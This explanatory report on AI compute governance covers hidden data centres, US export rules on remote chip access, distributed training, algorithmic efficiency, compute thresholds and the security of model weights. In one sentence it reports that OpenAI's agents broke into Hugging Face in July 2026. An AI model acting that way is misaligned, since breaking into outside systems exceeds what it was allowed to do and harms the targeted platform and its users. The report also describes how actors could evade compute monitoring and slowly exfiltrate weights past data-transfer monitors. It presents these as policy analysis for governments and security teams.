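In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The table shows every site in the top five by power or computing power.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
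| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | under 637,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | under 473 | 637,000 |

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing power every seven months. The biggest sites are getting easier to find because they use more electricity. But each megawatt supports more computing every year, so a cluster with a given amount of computing power needs less electricity and is getting easier to hide.

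### How large a site could stay hidden

Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The total comes from chip sales, so comparing it with the database is like a nuclear inspector comparing recorded material with what can be found. If electricity use is roughly proportional to computing power, the chips that Epoch AI hasn't located draw about 18 gigawatts. Most of them are missing because the database leaves out nearly all sites that opened before 2024 and many small ones, not because they are secret. But a secret 100-megawatt site would account for only about 0.6% of those 18 gigawatts, far too little for this comparison to reveal.

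Epoch AI acknowledges that its methods can miss many sites below 100 megawatts. With as much computing power per megawatt as the top four sites in the table, a 100-megawatt site would support roughly 80,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the cluster on which xAI trained Grok 3. Outsiders could therefore easily overlook a site big enough to train a model that was among the best in early 2025.

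Building design can also make a data centre's computing capacity harder to detect. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

An intelligence agency, with informants and better satellites, should find more data centres than a research institute working from public sources. Commercial analysts already cover more facilities. SemiAnalysis sells a model of the industry that tracks 5,000, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that this model is not public, so outsiders can't check it as they can check Epoch AI's published method. Under an AI agreement, satellite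 pictures could help inspectors look beyond the sites a state declares, which inspectors in Iraq mostly failed to do.

### Electricity as a signal

Electricity is a poor chokepoint. Many companies generate it, and a developer who can't get a grid connection can burn gas on site. It is more useful for helping to find large data centres, because a utility knows which customers want hundreds of megawatts.

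Requests for power are an unreliable clue, though. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (IFP, 2026) describes the long queues large projects face for grid connections, and *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports that "phantom" data centres have requested power without firm plans to build. Malaysia's government puts the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). That is more than the 19,600 megawatts that all 96 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database can draw, so much of it must be unused so far. One former project manager told Mustaffa that operators reserve power early to fix the price, which can pay even if they owe a penalty for not using it.

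A known site can also change its purpose. Meta's Prometheus site opened as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to cutting-edge AI work in early 2025. GlobeSt put its power at 319 megawatts, projected to exceed 1,360 by late 2026. Meter readings would show such a change better than permits or reservations, but they wouldn't show whose model the chips were training.

### Renting chips that can't be imported

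Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses a site, because rental deals are secret. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), DayOne, which owns the Malaysian site in the table, has ties to China mainly through ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

Until November 2026, American export controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips it could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips could stay in a country such as Malaysia while only data crossed the border.

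Garcia Herrero cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. She estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. Outsiders know little about who uses these data centres, and the share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

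BIS had already begun to deal with remote access in individual licences. A Federal Register (2026) notice from January made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient checking its customers and keeping unauthorised users out. A broader bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). According to Morrison Foerster, sites count together if a network lets them share work and data as a unified whole. The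 rule also applies when someone resells the chips or later starts using them for such customers.

Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The threat is to an operator's future chip purchases, which is sensible because BIS can't take back chips the operator already has.

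Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This leaves room for evasion, because the same chips can train a language model and a satellite or a ping couldn't detect the switch. The rule also created the separate licence for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and removed an unenforced control on model weights.

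BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to enforce it.

### A threshold of about one megawatt

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The number of H100s at the threshold is

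12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 1.25 kilowatts each, 758 H100s draw about 0.95 megawatts. Epoch AI says it can miss sites up to about a hundred times that size, and the chips could occupy one corner of a building full of other customers' machines. Four or five racks of newer Blackwell chips could do the same work.

No outside observer could enforce such a threshold, so the rule relies on operators to identify their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. A cloud company is in some ways well placed to do this because it has a contract, a payment record and a log of how many chips each customer uses. A customer who rents 758 chips for months is worth investigating.

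But the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is, and none of those records proves that. A front company in Singapore could pay its bills on time and use its chips normally. Like Nvidia, the operator also earns money from the customer it is supposed to be suspicious of. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator or supplier can't escape liability just by not asking. Proving what it was aware of is still difficult.

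One advantage of such a low threshold is that a customer would need a licence long before it had enough chips for a leading model. A cluster of 758 H100s is less than 1% of the size of the one that trained Grok 3. But the rule also covers a lot of ordinary business. Garcia Herrero thinks it reaches almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way sites are added together as issues for companies to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027.

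### Banks start asking questions

In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step towards closing loopholes. In Southeast Asia, the rule first affected lending. Banks had arranged $48 billion of loans for the region's data centres since 2023, by Garcia Herrero's count, and lenders could lose money if a borrower lost its chips or its main tenant.

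Citi and JPMorgan reportedly added terms about American export controls to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier of Megaspeed, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays or extra reviews, though nobody had reported a cancellation. By 4 December lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they held American licences before drawing money to buy chips, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026).

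Banks may turn out to be better inspectors than BIS, because they can demand to see tenancy contracts and withhold money until they are satisfied. But Chinese banks can lend instead. According to Garcia Herrero, fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion towards one ByteDance loan, which reportedly finances data centres in the region.

Malaysia is also taking on some of the checking. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia's government told data-centre operators not to host or serve them. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) reports that Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them and which AI chips they import. This would give inspectors some of the ownership records they now lack. Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of its approved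 investment in the first nine months of 2026. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

### Training across many sites

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of many unconnected operators and training one model on all of them. The sites might then legally count as linked, but the operators wouldn't have to know about each other. Matching Grok 3's cluster would take about 140 such sites.

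Large developers already divide training between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. They have very fast connections between sites that are themselves large enough to find. Training over the ordinary internet is much harder, because chips normally have to combine their results after every step, and a step takes seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights of two bytes each, one exchange is 144 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second would need

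144 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,152 seconds

or about 19 minutes, to send it.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, gets around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The sites compressed their results and exchanged them only every 100 steps, which cut the traffic by a factor of about 400. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers called the training run the largest of its kind.

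A common approximation puts training compute at six operations for each weight and each token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

If Grok 3's 100,000 chips ran for three months at 40% of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 650 times as many.

Part of that gap is technical. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so each extra site adds less, and slow or broken machines hold up the rest. Each site also needs enough memory for its own copy of the model, unless the sites split the model between them and exchange data far more often. But these projects also had few chips and little money. A state with 700 H100s at each site would have plenty of memory and could pay for better connections, so it could probably do more than the volunteers did. Keeping 140 rental contracts secret might be a bigger problem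 for it than the technical limits.

### Registering clusters

Some proposals would have governments track all large clusters, whoever uses them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft international agreement under which states would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to do that many, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration could not break the limit quickly by itself.

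Undeclared clusters would be hard to find. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, so inspectors would have to start from records of who owns each chip. No such records exist for most chips already sold, let alone for smuggled ones. The limit would also cover many universities and small companies that pose little danger. A higher limit would spare them but make it easier to train a forbidden model across several undeclared clusters.

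### Auditing what the chips are used for

A register would show where computing power is, but a government that wants to slow AI development also needs to know how developers use it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of their computing. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type and hours. It would then publish the share of computing spent on research that makes models more capable and the share spent on other work, such as serving customers. An outside auditor would check these figures.

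Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on research into more capable models and 19% on serving customers. They would cap the research share, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster by itself and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

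Dean and Larsen raise some of the best objections themselves. Safety research can also make models more capable, so it is hard to define what the cap covers. A company could mislabel jobs or run research on outside computers that never appear in its logs. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company capped at 15% could use 21%, which is 40% more than allowed. For a company with as many chips as Colossus 2, the excess would be about 67,000 H100-equivalents.

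Even so, an audit with that margin would detect a company that had kept its research share at 64%. It would not measure how much the company achieved with each hour of computing, so researchers who found more efficient methods could make up some of the lost time without breaking the cap.

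## Algorithms and the falling amount of computing power needed

A developer who can't get more chips can look for a better method. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lets developers reach a given ability with less training compute. It weakens every control on chips, because even if a government holds an actor to the same number of chips for years, the number the actor needs keeps falling.

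### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose a model takes *C*₀ operations to train today, and methods become *g* times as efficient every year. After *t* years, a model of the same ability takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that *g* is about six. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running for 100 days at 40% of its rated speed does about 3.46 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs

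10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 H100s

Two years later, a run that produced an equally capable model would need only 29,000 ÷ 6² ≈ 800.

The 29,000 chips draw about 36 megawatts, and Epoch AI can already miss a site of that size. The 800 chips draw one megawatt. The new American rule on remote access begins to apply at 758 H100s, which is barely below 800, so in two years a customer just under that threshold could train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations now.

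### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Models soon score close to 100% on any one test, which makes it hard to compare an old model with a new one. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability *A* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*A* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so any difference in ability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute at a fixed level of ability is then

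*g* = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Each family has only four models. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold gain.

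Other estimates also vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers 2012 to 2023 and implies about a threefold gain a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model.

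| Yearly gain | Basis of the figure | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3,200 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 800 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 360 |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 110 |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 8 |

In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. Other developers can easily match an inefficient model with much less compute. A government that wants to keep an ability out of reach cares how much compute others need to copy it, but it shouldn't expect a sixtyfold saving on a model that was efficient to begin with.

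The yearly gain may also be rising. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator where Cotra and Denain work, also concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). But broader measures of ability have not accelerated as much, so the faster fall in loss does not justify multiplying *g* by seven.

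### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that methods are more useful to some than to others, which the formula does not account for. They tried to identify the individual improvements behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of methods between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. These features explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold, at least for small models.

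Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In tests, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. The other came in 2022, when developers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge.

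Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at the scale of 2023, the two changes together produced a gain of about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7), out of the 3,360-fold total they could account for, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. However, their largest test model had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the scale they tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about a fifth of nine years of gains to the Transformer.

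If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a hobbyist with eight chips gets much less from a decade of research than the sixfold figure suggests. A state or company with 800 H100s should still get most of the gains, because in 100 days it could do about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times as many as it took to train Covenant-72B.

The scale at which gains from better algorithms are measured also matters less over one year than over ten. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and another the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. The new model would have taken 10²⁶ operations with the old methods, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it would have measured a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is small over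 one year, but over five years the two rates compound to about 400-fold and 100-fold.

### The leaders improve too

A company with many chips also benefits from better methods. If everyone becomes six times as efficient, an actor with a twentieth of the leader's computing power still has a twentieth. What changes is how long it takes to reach the level where the leader is now. If the follower has 1/*r* of the leader's computing power and learns every new method at once, the delay in years is

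*T* = ln *r* / ln *g*

Chinese companies will make about a twentieth as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. With *r* = 20 and *g* = 6, the delay *T* is 1.7 years. If the follower also doubled its computing power every year, the delay would shrink to 1.2 years.

Chips are needed for research as well as for training, however, which makes the delay longer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as one source of better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this:

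rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers think of ideas and use chips to test them. By this equation, a follower with equally good researchers and a twentieth of the leader's research compute would improve its methods at about a quarter of the leader's pace (20^−0.45 ≈ 0.26). If it had to discover everything itself, *T* would rise from 1.7 years to 6.4. The value of chip controls therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's methods spread.

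Tadepalli thinks the relationship is a reason for rules that restrict research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that cut the share of its chips used for research from 64% to 15% would progress at about half its former pace, if nothing else changed.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies normally keep their training compute secret. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss since 2023 and some facts about its compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that algorithmic progress was the main source of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account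 of the post, adds Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have taken more. According to the same discussion, the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic didn't get below 10²⁶ by leaving them out.

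Kaplan also wrote that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports this. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations, using 29,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each, would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments, generating training data and many smaller runs.

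Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". This view is closer to Kaplan's than it seems. If a method helps only in a large training run, its benefit counts as algorithmic progress, but a developer without the chips for such a run would never have seen it.

### Compute thresholds that go out of date

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the state threshold, but any trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations exceed the EU's.

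Anthropic supported SB 53, but since June it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

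David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and is about a hundred times below the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes the second claim hard to apply to most Claude models. The worry about burdening smaller developers is more reasonable, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A law can exempt small companies, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that California still has to make well.

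Lowering the threshold once won't be enough. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so by early 2027 a training run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model about as capable as one that took 10²⁶ when the law passed. In the 1990s officials kept raising the threshold for exported computers to exempt ordinary machines, but for AI training they would have to keep lowering it to cover the same capabilities. Each cut would bring more ordinary companies under the rules.

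International agreements have the same problem. The poster backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become large enough to need monitoring. How soon this becomes dangerous depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities require, which nobody knows yet.

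OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomed the data but did not want loss to be the main limit, because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns later from reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic rewards). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas customers would notice if it made its model worse. Kaplan would therefore add tests of the finished model, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

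### Can anyone track an algorithm?

An algorithm has no location or serial number, and copying it leaves the original in place. The two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified both came from papers that Google researchers published, in 2017 and 2022. The main lesson of the 2022 paper is that when a model's size doubles, the amount of training data should double too. Export controls could not have stopped that lesson from spreading once it was published.

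Companies now publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy may do more than any law to keep methods from spreading, but it also keeps governments from seeing how quickly their thresholds are going out of date.

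Even a company that publishes nothing has employees who know its methods and can leave. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A departing engineer isn't allowed to take documents, but nobody can check whether the new employer improved its training run with an idea the engineer remembered or an original one.

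On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

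Such a rule can work on a company that licenses its technology to a foreign partner or sets up a laboratory abroad, because the government can examine the contract and punish the business. It is much weaker against two engineers sharing a method in conversation. The exemption for published work is sensible, since requiring a licence can't make a published method secret again, but it also lets a company take a method out of the government's control by publishing it first.

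### Time, layers and resilience

If methods spread quickly, chip controls delay the arrival of a given level of AI ability by perhaps one or two years. That delay is still useful to a government with a plan for using the time.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. DeepSeek built a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by using memory better and training on synthetic data. But it went back to Nvidia's chips when it couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's, so it still needed good hardware despite its better methods.

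The British think tank would keep export controls and add compute thresholds for training, limits on who can run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all of these controls than around one. The think tank also warns that allies need to agree on the controls, or adversaries will use the gaps between national rules to get around them.

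The benefit of adding layers of control depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, one attempt in eight gets through. If the same attempts get past all three, half get through. Algorithmic progress makes the second case more likely, because an actor that needs only a few chips can stay below the training threshold, avoid the cloud and run its queries on its own chips. An actor that waits some months for someone to publish the weights of a comparable model can do the same.

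*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience means reducing the harm that a dangerous model can do, whoever has it. For example, fixing the flaws in a hospital's software makes it safer however few chips the attacker's model took to train, whereas a compute threshold weakens as training needs less computing power. Attackers with better models will still find new flaws. Resilience is also slow to develop, because hospitals take time to replace old systems and a vaccine factory takes years to plan and build. A 20-month delay from chip controls is therefore worth much more to a country that has already started.

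## Model weights

A model's weights are a single file containing the result of all the chips, data and research time used to develop the model. Anyone with a stolen or published copy can avoid most of the controls on those inputs, because they need no training run, almost no data and only a few people who know how to set up servers.

Before release, weights are the most concentrated input. A single company holds them and can sell the model's answers without giving customers the weights. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but it has to ship them to its customers. Once weights are public, any number of people can hold copies, and nobody can list everyone who has one.

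### Moving the file and running it

The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit a second would need

(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours, to send it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, it would take about 6.2 hours. Either file fits on an ordinary hard drive.

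The file is useless without chips whose memory can hold it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the trillion-weight model needs at least 13 of them. In practice it would run on 16, which fill two servers and leave room for the text the model is processing. Kimi K3 would need at least 35 chips, so it would run on five servers, which hold 40. At $2 an hour per chip, 40 H100s cost $80 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million at that price, enough to rent the 40 chips for 200 years.

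Controls on large clusters don't cover hardware this small. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which would require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, would leave out the two servers. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier.

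Chip controls limit how much someone can do with a model's weights. A thief who wanted to run as many AI agents as a large AI company does would need a data centre, which would leave traces.

### How companies guard the file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company should be able to stop. Most people in the field now use its terms.

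| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They range from bribing an employee to breaking in through a supplier. A company has to defend against all of them, because a thief needs only one to work. Even so, weights are easier to guard than methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can pass one on.

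A company can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and require a second person to approve any access. Some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, though the speaker expects companies to keep them only in data centres. Serving customers requires more copies, because every data centre that runs the model needs one.

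Companies disclose little about the security level they have reached, so the FAR.AI speaker had to estimate it. Anthropic came closest to disclosing its level in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It said these should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. That is close to SL3. Google DeepMind recommends security levels for models with certain dangerous abilities in its safety framework, but does not report there which levels it has reached.

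SL5 is still mostly a plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposed that the United States treat reaching it as a national project. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set out the requirements. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, so a company couldn't easily test whether it had met the standard.

### Limiting what leaves the building

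One of the protections that Anthropic described in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It relies on the size of the file. Customers' answers are text and take up very little space, so a transfer of a terabyte would be easy to notice.

Suppose a company sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is 400 gigabytes. If its monitors notice any unexplained rise of 1%, a thief can take at most 4 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, and a terabyte takes

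1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 days

Eight months is a long time for a theft to go unnoticed, and by then someone may well have published a comparable model for free. But a thief who accepted a slightly worse model could store each weight less precisely and take a smaller file. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and companies have to make large, legitimate transfers when they move whole models between their own data centres.

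### How far behind the published models are

Many developers publish their weights on purpose. Someone who can't get a leading model can wait for an open-weight one that is as good, so the value of keeping the leading model's weights secret depends on how long that wait is.

The latest measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

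Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is likely because public questions get into training data and inflate models' scores, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

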